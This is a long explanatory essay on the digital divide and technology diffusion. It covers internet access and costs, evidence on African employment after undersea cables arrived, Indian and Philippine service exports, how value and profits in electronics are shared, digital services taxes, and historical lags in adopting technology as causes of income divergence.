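People in high-income countries were 3.5 times as likely to be online as people in low-income ones, and they used 280 times as much data per person, or about 80 times as much per internet user. These ratios overstate the difference in welfare, since much of the traffic in rich countries is video, while a message to a doctor takes almost no data. Speed matters more for work. A one-gigabyte file takes about a minute to download at 143 megabits per second and more than five minutes at 25.

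Prices have fallen, and the median cost of a basic mobile data plan worldwide is now 1.2 percent of average income. But ITU's *Internet access prices continue to fall* (2025) found that subscribers in low-income countries spend about 22 times as much of their income on mobile broadband as those in high-income countries. A fixed connection in low-income countries, where one exists, costs more than a quarter of average income.

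ITU (2025) also reports that countries where mobile data is expensive relative to income have fewer internet users and less data traffic per subscription. Cheaper plans would probably help, but some of this pattern must come from poverty itself. Where average income is low, the same plan takes up a larger share of it, and people also have less to spend on a phone.

### Submarine cables and African jobs

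Until the late 2000s, much of Africa connected to the rest of the world through satellites or a few older cables. New undersea cables then reached different countries at different times. *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (Hjort and Poulsen, 2019) used the arrival dates to estimate how faster internet affected employment.

Each country already had main cables running overland between its cities. When an undersea cable landed, people close to an overland cable could get a faster connection, while people further away noticed little change. Hjort and Poulsen compared the change in employment in these two kinds of place. Suppose employment rose from 60 to 66 percent near the overland cables and from 58 to 60 percent elsewhere. Employment near the cables would probably have risen by 2 points anyway, so Hjort and Poulsen would attribute the other 4 points to the internet.

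Three sets of surveys covered 12 countries: Benin, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Ghana, Kenya, Madagascar, Mozambique, Namibia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa, Tanzania and Togo. Employment rates rose by about 3 percent in the South African data and by 7 and 13 percent in the two multi-country surveys. Most of the additional jobs were in higher-skill occupations, but less educated workers also gained. Hjort and Poulsen found little sign that connected places had simply taken jobs from others. In the countries with firm data, more businesses opened, and firms became more productive and exported more.

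David Roodman challenged these results in a 2024 comment. Hjort and Poulsen had counted people as connected if they were within 500 metres of an overland cable, but most of the surveys recorded locations less precisely than that. When Roodman located the survey sites differently and reconsidered the 500-metre limit, most of the effects did not hold up. Hjort and Tian (2025), in *The Economic Impact of Internet Connectivity in Developing Countries*, concede that it is very difficult to define how far a connection reaches from a main cable, because the distance depends so much on local equipment and terrain. The size of the employment gain is therefore in serious doubt, and the evidence that there was any gain depends partly on studies that used other methods.

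Undersea cables also do less for landlocked countries. When the study came out, the American Economic Association reported that a high-definition film took about an hour to download in Kenya and more than ten hours in neighbouring Ethiopia. Hjort said very little traffic crossed the borders, although overland cables appeared to connect the countries on maps.

### Evidence from other developing countries

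Hjort and Tian reviewed 153 studies and concluded that the internet had sizeable economic effects in many settings, though not in all. One of the broadest, by Chiplunkar and Goldberg (2022), covered 14 low- and middle-income countries as operators introduced 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for ordinary web use. Operators expanded 3G more slowly in areas with frequent lightning, and Chiplunkar and Goldberg used this difference to separate the effect of coverage from that of local prosperity. A 10-percentage-point increase in coverage raised the employment rate by 2.1 percentage points.

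This method has a weakness too, because lightning can also disrupt the power supply. But it doesn't depend on distance from a cable, so Roodman's objections don't apply. An experiment in the Philippines is harder to fault. Blumenstock and colleagues (2024) randomly chose which rural places got phone and internet towers, and found large economic benefits, especially for self-employed people and those who migrated for work.

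Women gained more than men in the 14-country study. Coverage raised the share of women in the labour force by 4.9 percentage points, from 39 percent, while the share of men changed little or fell slightly. Some of these women started small businesses, but others took unpaid work on farms, so higher employment doesn't always mean higher earnings. In Tanzania, mobile broadband did not change the overall share of women working, but skilled women moved from farming into self-employment and family businesses.

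Online recruitment has had mixed results. In South Africa, training job-seekers to use a professional networking site raised their employment rate from 70 to 77 percent. In India, access to a job portal made people hold out for higher wages and search longer. Hjort and Tian also found no consistent pattern in whether the internet favours skilled workers. In China, firms with more educated workers benefited most from faster connections, while in rural Nigeria employment rose even among the least educated.

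Hjort and Tian point out that growth in many poor countries sped up in the 1980s and 1990s, when hardly anyone there was online. So even with gains like these, the internet is not the main cause of growth in poor countries.

### Exporting services from India and the Philippines

A programmer in Bangalore or a call-centre worker in Manila can serve an American customer remotely. At first, Indian software companies sent many of their programmers to clients' offices abroad. Satellite links, and later undersea cables, let them do more of the work in India, where wages were much lower.

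The World Bank estimates that in 2024 countries exported $4.8 trillion of services that can be delivered online, from software and call centres to insurance and consulting. India's share was 6 percent, or about $290 billion. In the Philippines, the outsourcing industry had revenue of $38 billion in 2024 and about 1.8 million workers, according to its industry association.

India was training large numbers of engineers long before the internet, and many graduates spoke English. From 1991 the government's Software Technology Parks gave exporters satellite links, duty-free equipment and tax relief on their profits. The state then gave up its telephone monopoly, which made connections cheaper. The Philippines had fewer engineers but many graduates who spoke English and knew American culture, which suited call centres. It opened telecoms to competition in the 1990s, and a 1995 law offered tax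 breaks to companies in special economic zones.

The jobs also encouraged schooling. Oster and Steinberg (2013), reviewed by Hjort and Tian, found that when a call centre or similar business opened in India, enrolment rose in nearby primary schools. The jobs seem to have given parents a new reason to educate their children. Huang described the reverse in countries that fell behind in the Green Revolution.

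Few other poorer countries export online services on India's scale. High-income countries still account for 84 percent of these exports. Low-income countries together export less than $1 billion, or under $2 per person, compared with about $200 per person in India. Ireland is the largest exporter of information technology services, with 24 percent of the world total against India's 11 percent, but the World Bank attributes Ireland's lead mainly to the way big technology companies arrange their taxes.

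Language only partly explains which countries export information technology services. China exports nearly as much as India, while several African countries that use English in their schools export very little. A foreign client may want to hire hundreds of graduates in one city and expects a steady power supply. Mensah and Traore (2024) found that fast internet in Africa made foreign investment in finance and technology services more likely, but mostly in countries with reliable electricity. Countries that succeeded early also have an advantage over newcomers, because they have experienced managers and firms that clients already trust. No study has properly separated these causes, and a new exporter would probably have to deal with several at once.

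Information technology exports grew fastest in Cambodia and Uzbekistan in 2023, though each country still had less than 1 percent of the world market. Uzbekistan requires its larger technology firms to earn at least 10 percent of their revenue abroad, rising to 50 percent by 2028. This rule may push capable firms to look for foreign customers, but it doesn't train programmers. Newcomers are also entering the market just as AI threatens some of the work.

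### What free services are worth

GDP adds up what people pay for goods and services. A free web search adds nothing to GDP directly, although the advertising that funds it is part of the price of other products. GDP therefore leaves out most of the benefit to users.

Economists can estimate this missing benefit by asking people how much money they would need to go without a service. Someone who would give up a messaging app for a month for $20, but not for $15, values a month's use at between $15 and $20. In *The Digital Welfare of Nations* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues gave nearly 40,000 people in 13 countries choices of this kind about ten popular digital services. They used real incentives to encourage honest answers.

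Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that the ten services were worth more than $2.5 trillion a year to users in these countries, or about 6 percent of their combined GDP. Relative to income, the benefit was larger for poorer people and in poorer countries. The researchers concluded that free services reduce inequality in welfare within and between countries.

That conclusion may not extend to the poorest countries. Most of the 13 countries were rich, with Mexico and Romania at the poorer end, and people who are offline get no direct benefit from a free service. Suppose a free service is worth 10 percent of income to users in a poor country and 5 percent to users in a rich one. If 32 percent of people are online in the poor country and 93 percent in the rich one, the average benefit across the population is 3.2 percent of income in the poor country and about 4.7 percent in the rich one.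 Free services would then widen the gap between the two countries, even though users in the poor country gained more relative to their income.

The way the question is asked also affects the answer. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to keep it, because they can't pay more than they have. In an earlier study by Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), the median American wanted $17,530 to go without search engines for a year, but that choice was hypothetical. For Facebook, which the researchers did pay some participants to stop using, the median in 2016 was about $48 a month.

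Social media poses a deeper problem, because people may use an app mainly to avoid being left out. Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) found that American students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while their fellow students stayed on it, but would have paid an average of $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. The usual method would count TikTok as a benefit to these students, even though on average they would have preferred a world without it.

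This objection is much weaker for maps or search, which are useful whether or not a person's friends have them. The gains from free services are probably large, but 6 percent of GDP is a rough figure, and some of the researchers behind it worked for Meta, which owns Facebook. A family also can't spend these gains on food or school fees, so they don't make up for low earnings.

### The World Bank's verdict in 2016 and what has changed

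In its 2016 World Development Report, *Digital Dividends*, the World Bank concluded that digital technology had spread quickly but that its benefits for growth, jobs and public services had lagged. About 3.2 billion people were online, more than three times as many as ten years earlier. The Bank blamed the shortfall partly on the number of people still offline and partly on missing "analog complements": rules that let new firms compete, workers with the right skills, and governments that answer to their citizens. Digital technology needed these complements much as the new wheat and rice needed fertiliser and irrigation.

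Later research on schools supports the point about complements, in this case teaching. A Chinese programme used satellite internet to bring lessons from urban teachers to more than 100 million rural students. Bianchi and colleagues (2022) estimated that it cut the urban-rural gap in education by 21 percent and in earnings by 78 percent. In Peru, by contrast, Malamud and colleagues (2019) found that giving children internet access at home did not improve their school results, because they used it for entertainment.

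The number of people online has almost doubled since 2016, and there is now better evidence that internet connections can raise employment. Low-income countries have only just begun to catch up in the share of people online. Their share rose by 3.4 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 2.3 points in high-income countries. But the World Bank now finds that gaps in affordability and quality have widened. Between 2023 and 2024, median fixed broadband speeds rose by more than 50 percent in high- and upper-middle-income countries and barely changed elsewhere.

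Satellites in low orbit can bring fast connections to places that cables don't reach. In 2023 tests in Nigeria and Rwanda, Starlink, SpaceX's satellite service, was almost twice as fast as other fixed providers. Starlink may greatly help a rural clinic or business, but most people who are still offline already have a mobile signal, and a household that can't afford a smartphone is unlikely to buy a satellite dish.

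## Who kept the profits from electronics, phones and the internet

Companies that invent a technology usually keep only a small part of its value to society. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2 percent of the social value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. That figure is an average for the whole economy, and the companies that design smartphones and run the largest internet platforms have done much better. Most of them are in a few countries, and the countries where their users live have found it hard to tax them.

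### How Nordhaus reached 2.2 percent

Company accounts mix the profits from innovation with the ordinary return on buildings and machinery, so Nordhaus inferred the profits from innovation using data on productivity, prices and total profits. If innovators kept the whole benefit of a cheaper production method, prices would stay the same and profits would rise. If rivals copied the method at once, prices would fall by as much as costs. He found that buyers received nearly all the gain in American business outside farming.

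He estimates that innovators at first keep about 7 percent of the value of an innovation, and that their profits then shrink by about 20 percent a year as rivals catch up. If a new process permanently saves $100 a year, the innovator earns $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and $35 in total. With future money discounted at 9 percent a year, the innovator's share of the savings is 2.2 percent.

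The 20 percent is partly a judgement, and the result depends on it. If profits shrank by only 10 percent a year, the share in this example would be 3.3 percent. Nordhaus also attributed all productivity growth to innovation, including growth from better management and public research that no company could have charged for. This probably makes the share look smaller than it would be for patented products alone. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), Nordhaus added estimates for major industries and again concluded that innovators kept a tiny fraction of the gains.

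An economy-wide average is a poor guide to what one dominant company keeps. Google has led internet search for more than 20 years, helped by the data its users generate and the advertisers they attract. If an innovator kept 30 percent at first and its profits shrank by only 5 percent a year, its share in the same example would be about 19 percent.

The estimate also leaves out where the users live. Suppose a technology is worth $1,000 to the world and its supplier keeps $22. A country with 1 percent of the users gains a little under $10. The supplier's home country gains the $22 on top of whatever its own users get.

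### Royalties and the price of a phone

Some of this money crosses borders as royalties, the fees that companies pay to use patents, software and brands. In the early 2020s the United States received well over $100 billion a year in royalties and paid less than half as much. China paid around $45 billion a year and received less than a third of that. Low-income countries received almost nothing but paid little, since they had few factories making licensed products.

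Royalty figures are a poor guide to who finally gets the money. Ireland has been one of the world's largest payers of royalties because American technology companies route their foreign sales through Irish subsidiaries. When someone in Kenya buys a phone, the price includes the cost of the design, so no separate royalty leaves Kenya.

Researchers can get a clearer picture of who profits from a device by identifying its components, estimating what each one cost and using the suppliers' accounts to work out their profits. Dedrick (2012) divided up the price of a $299 iPod in this way, and Kraemer, Linden and Dedrick (2011) did the same for the iPhone 4 in *Capturing Value in Global Networks*. The iPhone column leaves out shops' margins, so the two columns are not fully comparable.

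| Share of the price (%) | iPod | iPhone 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's margin | 25 | 58.5 |
| Distribution and retail | 25 | not included |
| Other American companies' profits | 2 | 2.4 |
| Japanese companies' profits | 9 | 0.5 |
| South Korean companies' profits | 1 | 4.7 |
| Taiwanese companies' profits | 1 | 0.5 |
| Materials, labour and other items | 36 | 33 |

Assembling and testing the iPod cost $3.86, or 1.3 percent of its price. Chinese workers' wages came to less than 2 percent of the price of the iPhone.

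Apple's margin is larger than its suppliers' profits in the strict sense, because it also has to cover research, marketing and administration. Much of that spending pays American salaries, so most of the money stays in the United States. Trade statistics give almost the opposite impression. Wright (2017), in *Analyzing Apple Products*, notes that each iPad theoretically added $275 to the American trade deficit, although Apple received most of the benefit.

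Selling a well-known product does not guarantee large profits. Dedrick, Kraemer and Linden found in *Who profits from innovation in global value chains* that notebook computer makers kept a much smaller share of the value than Apple did with the iPod. Most of them bought their processors from Intel and their operating system from Microsoft, so customers could easily switch to a rival's similar machine. Apple combined its own design and software with an online music shop, which made the iPod harder to replace.

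The same difference appeared among smartphones. Dedrick and Kraemer (2017), in *Intangible assets and value capture in global value chains*, found that Apple took most of the industry's profits because of its high prices, large margins and worldwide sales. Most people in poor countries buy cheaper phones from companies with thinner margins, so they contribute little to supplier profits and have gained more from competition between handset makers than they could from any change in Apple's margin.

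### How Taiwan, South Korea and China moved beyond assembly

Taiwan and South Korea began by assembling radios, televisions and simple components for foreign companies in the 1960s. Taiwan's government set up a research institute that licensed chip technology from the American company RCA in 1976 and sent engineers there to learn it. In 1987 the government and the Dutch company Philips became the main investors in TSMC, which manufactures chips that other companies design. TSMC now has more than half of its revenue left after production costs, while Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles most iPhones, has about 6 percent left.

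In South Korea, Samsung licensed a memory-chip design from the American company Micron in 1983. It lost money on chips for several years, but profits from its other businesses and cheap credit, which the government encouraged, let it keep investing. By the early 1990s it was the world's largest producer of the main type of memory chip. This is why South Korean suppliers gained much more from the iPhone 4 than from the iPod.

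China started later and, at first, did little more than assembly. The economist Yuqing Xing calculated that China contributed $6.50 of the $179 factory cost of an iPhone 3G in 2009, or 3.6 percent. For the iPhone X, released in 2017, he put the figure at $104 of $409, or about 25 percent. The share rose because Chinese companies had begun to supply parts as well. These are shares of cost, so they don't show how much profit the Chinese suppliers made. China also developed its own phone brands, including Huawei and Xiaomi, so the designer's margin on those phones stayed in China.

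Assembly work did not automatically lead to these stages. Malaysia has had foreign chip factories since the early 1970s and still mainly does assembly, packaging and testing. Taiwan and South Korea spent public money on engineers and risky investments well before they could be sure of a return.

### Where the platforms' owners are

Internet platforms are even more concentrated in a few countries than electronics. UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, reported in its *Digital Economy Report 2019* that American and Chinese companies accounted for 90 percent of the market value of the world's 70 largest digital platforms. Europe had 4 percent, and Africa and Latin America together had 1 percent.

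Market value is what investors think a company's future profits are worth, so it can rise or fall much faster than profits. A company's shareholders may also be in a different country from its headquarters. South Africa's Naspers paid $32 million for almost half of the Chinese platform Tencent in 2001, and its stake was later worth more than $100 billion. That investment was exceptional, and few people in poor countries own shares in any platform, directly or through a pension.

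A government can still collect part of a foreign company's profits through tax. Colonial and Latin American governments could at least tax foreign-owned utilities, which needed power stations on their territory to supply their cities. A search engine can serve users from abroad, which makes its owner's profits harder for their governments to tax.

### Why the users' countries collected so little tax

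Under the traditional rules, a country can generally tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a physical presence there, such as an office or factory. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) explains that this let highly digital multinationals earn money in a country without creating a taxable presence. For example, a company in Dublin can sell online advertisements to a shop in Nairobi and show them to Kenyan users without having an office in Kenya.

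Opening a local office may not change much, because the subsidiary might only do marketing for its parent company, which pays it enough to cover its costs and leave a small profit. The rest of the profit goes to whichever subsidiary owns the software and the brand, often in a low-tax country. Concern about such profit shifting led the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the G20 to organise talks that grew to include more than 140 countries.

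The talks produced a two-part plan. Pillar Two is a 15 percent minimum tax on large multinationals' profits. Pillar One, according to the Tax Foundation, would require some of the largest multinationals to pay part of their income tax where their consumers are. Its main component, Amount A, covered companies with more than €20 billion in annual revenue and profits above 10 percent of revenue. The countries where these companies had customers would have shared the right to tax a quarter of the profits above that 10 percent.

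Many governments went ahead with digital services taxes, which take a percentage of a large digital company's revenue from local users. France has charged 3 percent since 2019.

To compare the options, suppose a platform sells $100 million of advertising in a country with a 25 percent corporate tax rate. Its profit margin is 30 percent everywhere, and its local marketing office reports a profit of $500,000.

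| Rule | What the country taxes | Tax collected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tax on all profit from local sales | $30 million of profit | $7.5 million |
| Traditional rules | $0.5 million of profit | $125,000 |
| Digital services tax of 3 percent | $100 million of revenue | $3 million |
| Amount A | $5 million of profit | $1.25 million |

In this example, a digital services tax brings in more than twice as much as Amount A, and the government can introduce it alone. Its main flaw is that companies owe it even when they make no profit, as Bunn (2024) told the US Congress. The 3 percent tax takes 10 percent of a company's profit if its profit margin is 30 percent, but 60 percent if its margin is 5 percent.

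The platforms may also pass the tax on to their customers. Google has added surcharges to advertisers' bills in several countries with such taxes, and Amazon raised its fees for French sellers. Where that happens, local businesses pay at least part of a tax that the government meant to fall on foreign shareholders.

The Congressional Research Service's *The OECD/G20 Pillar 1 and Digital Services Taxes* examines two arguments for giving users' countries more tax revenue. One is that digital companies don't pay their fair share, a problem that Pillar Two, the minimum tax, arguably solves. But most of the extra revenue from Pillar Two goes to the countries where companies book their profits or have their headquarters, so it does little for a country that has only users.

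The second argument is that users help create a platform's value by supplying content and data. The report replies that users already receive free services in exchange. This is a reasonable objection to a special tax on platforms, but countries also tax foreign-owned mines and factories that benefit local people. Whether a company should be able to avoid local tax by having no local office is a separate question.

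### Amount A fails and the tariff threats begin

More than 130 countries agreed to the two pillars in principle in October 2021. The treaty for Amount A, which the OECD published in October 2023, would have made members drop their digital services taxes. According to VATupdate's *OECD publishes multilateral treaty to replace national digital services taxes* (2023), at least 30 countries, together home to at least 60 percent of the affected multinationals, had to ratify it. So many of those companies were American that the treaty could not take effect without the United States.

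The United States did not ratify the treaty. Early in 2025 the White House condemned the "Global Tax Deal" and ordered an investigation into foreign taxes it considered discriminatory, according to the Tax Policy Center's *A Primer on Digital Service Taxes and the OECD's Two Pillars* (2025). The deadlines for signing and ratifying the treaty passed. The accounting firm EY (2026) reported that by May 2026 Kenneth Kies, a senior US Treasury official, was calling Pillar One "dead".

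Opposition to digital services taxes in Washington extends beyond the Trump administration. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat introduced a House resolution warning that countries with these taxes risked retaliation, according to Bloomberg Tax's *House Tax Writers Say Digital Services Taxes Risk US Retaliation* (2026). Later that month Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on all goods from any country that imposed such a tax. Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026) notes that more than a dozen countries have these taxes, which typically apply only to the largest technology companies, such as Meta, Alphabet and Amazon.

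Such a threat is hardest on countries with small digital markets. A government that expects the tax to raise $5 million a year could put hundreds of millions of dollars of clothing or coffee exports at risk. Larger economies have also backed down. India abolished its last levy on foreign digital companies in 2025, and Canada dropped its tax the same year after Trump broke off trade talks.

The European Union is considering a joint tax. António Costa, the president of the European Council, has proposed one for companies with global revenue above €750 million and at least €50 million in Europe, according to *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* (Kitson, 2026). Every member state would have to agree, and Ireland, Sweden, Malta and the Netherlands are reluctant. The US State Department has rejected the idea.

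International talks continue, but with less ambition. Members of the OECD-led group have committed to a new dialogue instead of trying to revive the Amount A treaty, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Tax Take*. In May 2026 the G7 finance ministers asked the OECD for a progress report by the end of the year.

Many developing countries would rather negotiate at the United Nations, where they have more votes. Governments are drafting a UN tax convention, with a separate agreement on income from cross-border services, and plan to finish in 2027. The United States walked out of the talks in 2025. At the session in Nairobi, African countries wanted to change the draft so that members would "adopt" measures against harmful tax practices rather than only "explore" them, according to Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025). Mexico, Switzerland, Spain and others opposed the change. Even under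 a strong convention, governments will collect little from the platforms if the countries where the platforms are based stay out.

### How much poor countries could have collected

Amount A would bring the poorest countries little money. In 2023 the OECD estimated that it would raise worldwide tax revenue by $17 billion to $32 billion a year. Low-income countries produce a little over half a percent of world output. If they received the same share of the added revenue, they would get roughly $100 million to $200 million between them, or less than 30 cents per person. The actual amount would depend on how much their people spent on the covered companies' products.

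Kenya has tried on its own to collect more tax from digital companies. It introduced a 1.5 percent digital services tax in 2021, then replaced it at the end of 2024 with a 30 percent tax on foreign digital companies' profits, which the law sets at 10 percent of their Kenyan sales. The new tax amounts to 3 percent of sales, twice the old rate.

Taxing platforms would do less for poor countries than getting more of their people online, because users have usually gained far more than suppliers. The survey that valued ten popular digital services at more than $2.5 trillion a year covered users in only 13 countries. Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Meta, which own many of those services, made a combined worldwide profit of about $113 billion in 2023. Even if the survey overstated the value fivefold, users in those countries would have gained more than four times as much as the two companies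 earned. Those profits went to companies based in California, while users gained in every country where people could get online.

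## Two centuries of technology diffusion and the income gap

Electricity took generations to reach many poor countries, and mobile phones reached them about a decade later than rich ones. Even after both technologies arrived, people in poor countries used them less. The economist Diego Comin, working with Bart Hobijn and later with Martí Mestieri, measured how common this pattern has been since the Industrial Revolution. Adoption delays have shortened most in poorer countries, but the gap in how heavily countries use new technologies has grown. Incomes also diverged for most of this period. Since about 2000, poorer countries have on average grown faster than richer ones, a shift that began before many of their people had phones.

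### How one curve gives both the lag and the intensity

Records rarely show when a technology first reached a country, but they often show how many telephones or spindles the country had in later years. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) uses such later records to estimate when 15 technologies arrived in 166 countries. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) extends the method to intensity of use and covers 25 technologies in 139 countries.

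On a logarithmic scale, the curve of a country's telephone lines relative to national income climbs steeply at first and then flattens over time. Other countries' curves have much the same shape but different positions. If one country's curve lies 30 years to the right of another's, it got telephones 30 years later, a delay called the adoption lag. If its curve lies lower, its intensity of use is lower, however long it has had telephones.

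A simplified version of the equation is

ln(use ÷ income) = a + b × t + c × ln(t − v − D)

where t is the year, v is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag, so t − v − D is the number of years since the technology arrived. The values of b and c are the same in every country. Each country has its own a, which moves its curve up or down, and its own D, which moves it sideways. The full version also allows for output per worker and for trends shared by a whole group of countries.

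The last term makes it possible to tell a late start from low use. It grows by 0.69c between years 5 and 10 after a technology arrives, but by less than 0.1c between years 50 and 55. So if growth in telephones is slowing sharply, the country must have got them recently, and if growth is nearly steady, the country has had them for decades.

Comin and Mestieri first estimated b and c from the United States, Britain and France, which have the longest records, and then used those values to estimate a and D for all the countries. This works only if the curve bends in the same way everywhere. When they let the bend vary between countries, the difference was not statistically significant in 94 percent of cases. This supports the assumption, but a short or noisy record could hide a real difference.

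They had data on 1,841 country-technology pairs and kept 65 percent of the resulting estimates, discarding those that were imprecise or that put a technology's arrival well before its invention. Most of the impossible dates came from records that missed the early, curved part of a technology's spread, which is needed to estimate the lag. In an earlier version of their study, Comin and Hobijn (2008) also discarded about a third of their 1,278 estimates. The discarded cases are unlikely to be a random sample, because poor countries tend to have shorter records.

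### Lags and intensities, from spindles to the internet

Comin and Mestieri found an average lag of 42 years across all 25 technologies. The table gives some of their results:

| Technology | Invention date used | Countries with usable estimates | Average lag (years) | Average intensity (% of Western level) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spindles | 1779 | 23 | 130 | 83 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 40 | 110 | 75 |
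| Railway freight | 1825 | 43 | 69 | 72 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 54 | 49 | 34 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 75 | 47 | 48 |
| Fertiliser | 1910 | 92 | 43 | 38 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 71 | 14 | 48 |
| Internet | 1983 | 42 | 6 | 47 |

The study gives intensity as a natural logarithm, relative to the average of 17 Western countries, including Japan. The average for electricity is −0.74, which means 48 percent of the Western level (exp(−0.74) = 0.48). The averages include the Western countries, so the figures for poor countries alone would be lower.

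The percentages are also on the model's productivity scale. In the model, raising intensity by 1 percent increases the amount a country produces with a technology by about 4.6 percent, so the gaps in actual quantities are much wider than the gaps in the table. For example, an intensity of 48 percent for electricity means that a country generated much less than 48 percent as much electricity as a Western country with the same income.

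The lags for recent technologies look surprisingly short. An average lag of 14 years from 1973 would put mobile phones in the typical country by 1987, yet the least developed countries did not reach five subscriptions per 100 people until 2005. This is partly because a country with a lower adoption curve takes longer to reach any given level of use, even if the technology arrived early. The sample probably matters too, since only 42 countries have a usable estimate for the internet and many of the last to connect may be missing.

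The data are also old, from a collection that Comin and Hobijn released in 2009. The study's income simulations stop in 2000, when mobile phones were still rare in sub-Saharan Africa. The estimates for phones and the internet therefore cover an early stage of their spread and don't measure how heavily poor countries use them now.

Adoption lags were falling long before the digital era. Comin and Hobijn found that newer technologies had spread faster than older ones throughout the two centuries they studied. Japan cut its lags relative to other industrial countries as it grew rich, and so did the fast-growing East Asian economies after the Second World War. In the published version of their paper, they estimate that differences in when technologies arrived account for at least a quarter of income differences between countries.

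### The same machines in different cotton mills

A country can also have a technology early and get little from it. India had a steam-powered cotton mill by 1817, but almost a century later its textile workers still produced far less than British ones. *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?* (Clark, 1987) compared cotton mills across the world around 1910, when most mills outside North America used British machinery. The first Indian mills were copies of British ones, down to the stones under the machines. In 1895, 27 of Bombay's 55 mill managers were British.

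Clark's figures for weaving show how much output per worker differed. The last column is the product of the first two, and the New England row uses the average output of an American loom.

| | Looms per worker | Cloth per loom per hour (yards) | Cloth per worker per hour (yards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New England | 8.0 | 5.2 | 41 |
| England | 3.8 | 6.1 | 23 |
| Japan | 1.6 | 6.0 | 10 |
| China | 1.5 | 4.0 | 6 |

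A Japanese loom produced almost as much cloth in an hour as an English one, but each Japanese worker tended fewer than half as many looms. Chinese mills had both low output per loom and few looms per worker.

Low wages alone don't seem to explain this. A mill owner who pays little can afford extra workers, but hiring them makes sense only if they save something else, for instance by getting more cloth out of each machine. Clark found that low-wage mills in 1910 generally got less cloth per machine. He also ruled out inferior machinery, cheaper cotton and inexperience as the main cause. Mills in the American South were growing almost as fast as China's and hired people who had never worked in a factory, yet each worker tended more than five times as many machines as a Chinese worker did.

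These differences cancelled much of the advantage of cheap labour. Chinese wages were 11 percent of British wages. Clark calculates that if Chinese mills had needed no more workers per machine than British mills, they could have earned about 33 percent a year on their capital, compared with 8 percent in Britain. At that rate, $1 million invested in Shanghai would have grown to $295 million in 20 years. In 1911 Britain still supplied 81 percent of the world's net exports of cotton yarn and cloth.

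Clark attributes the remaining gap to local culture, but he inferred this by ruling out other causes, without measuring culture directly. His staffing figures are more convincing than his explanation of them. The figures also show a limit of the diffusion data, in which a spindle in Shanghai counts the same as one in Massachusetts. What workers produced with their spindles may therefore have differed widely, even though the gap in spindle intensity was small.

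### Shorter delays but wider gaps in use

Comin and Mestieri fitted trend lines to their estimates of lags and intensities by date of invention. For a technology invented in 1820, the lines imply a lag of about 37 years in Western countries and 79 years elsewhere. For one invented in 1983, the lags are about 11 and 14 years, so the difference fell from 42 years to about three. Over the same period, intensity of use outside the West fell from 55 percent of the Western level to 24 percent.

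The trend in lags is much clearer than the trend in intensity. Outside the West, a technology's invention date explains only 11 percent of the variation in intensity. The drop in intensity also seems to have come early. Average intensity is high for spindles, ships and railways and lower for most later technologies, but it is about the same for the internet as for electricity. This comparison is rough because the mix of countries differs by technology. Comin and Mestieri found, however, that a steady decline fitted their data better than a single drop around 1860.

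They then put both trends into a model of economic growth to estimate their effect on incomes. In the model, technology improves faster from 1765, the year of James Watt's steam engine, which raises long-run income growth from 0.2 to 2 percent a year. Faster growth means that the same delay in adopting technology leads to a much larger income gap. If two countries differ only by a 42-year lag, the leader is about 9 percent richer when incomes grow by 0.2 percent a year, but eventually 2.3 times as rich when they grow by 2 percent.

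In 1820 average income per person in Western countries was about twice the average elsewhere, and by 2000 it was about seven times as high. Comin and Mestieri put the widening at 3.9-fold, and ran the model with and without each trend:

| | Widening of the income gap, 1820–2000 |
|---|---|
| Actual | 3.9-fold |
| Simulation with both trends | 2.95-fold |
| Lags converge, intensity gap stays at its early level | almost none |
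| Intensity diverges, lags stay at their early level | 3.5-fold |

Lags in adopting new technologies account for about half of the simulated income divergence between countries in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth century, shorter lags helped poorer countries, but the growing gap in how much countries used the technologies more than offset this.

The simulation with both trends reproduces about three-quarters of the actual widening. This accounting result shows how much of the income gap is associated with differences in technology, but not what caused those differences. The model uses a single number to represent everything that makes a country use a technology less, from taxes to missing roads and scarce credit. Comin and Mestieri state that they do not try to explain why use diverged. They checked whether newer technologies needed more capital or were more often general-purpose,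 but found no promising pattern.

Poverty may also partly explain low use. The main estimates assume that demand for a technology rises in proportion to income, but Comin and Mestieri estimated from American, British and French history that it rose considerably faster. Allowing for this reduced the simulated widening to 2.62-fold, which is still most of the actual change. A harder problem is that a factor such as poor schooling could keep a country poor and also reduce its use of many technologies. The model would then count some of the income lost to poor schooling as an effect of technology.

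The result therefore doesn't mean that a government could close the income gap simply by getting people to use a technology more. For instance, Kenyan households that received free electricity connections showed no measurable rise in living standards.

### From divergence to slow convergence

Few poor countries have income figures for the nineteenth century, but Pritchett (1997), in *Divergence, Big Time*, showed that incomes had diverged by setting a lower limit on what they could have been. He argued that no country's income per person in 1870 could have been below $250 a year, in 1985 dollars adjusted for local prices. The lowest five-year average in the modern data was $275, in Ethiopia in the early 1960s. He estimated that at $250, about 765 of every 1,000 children would have died before age five. Demographers think a population can't sustain itself if more than about 600 do.

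Between 1870 and 1960, income per person in the United States grew at least fourfold. A country that started with $250 or more per person and grew as fast would have had at least $1,000 by 1960. Of the 125 countries with data, 42 were below $1,000 that year, so they must have grown more slowly than the United States.

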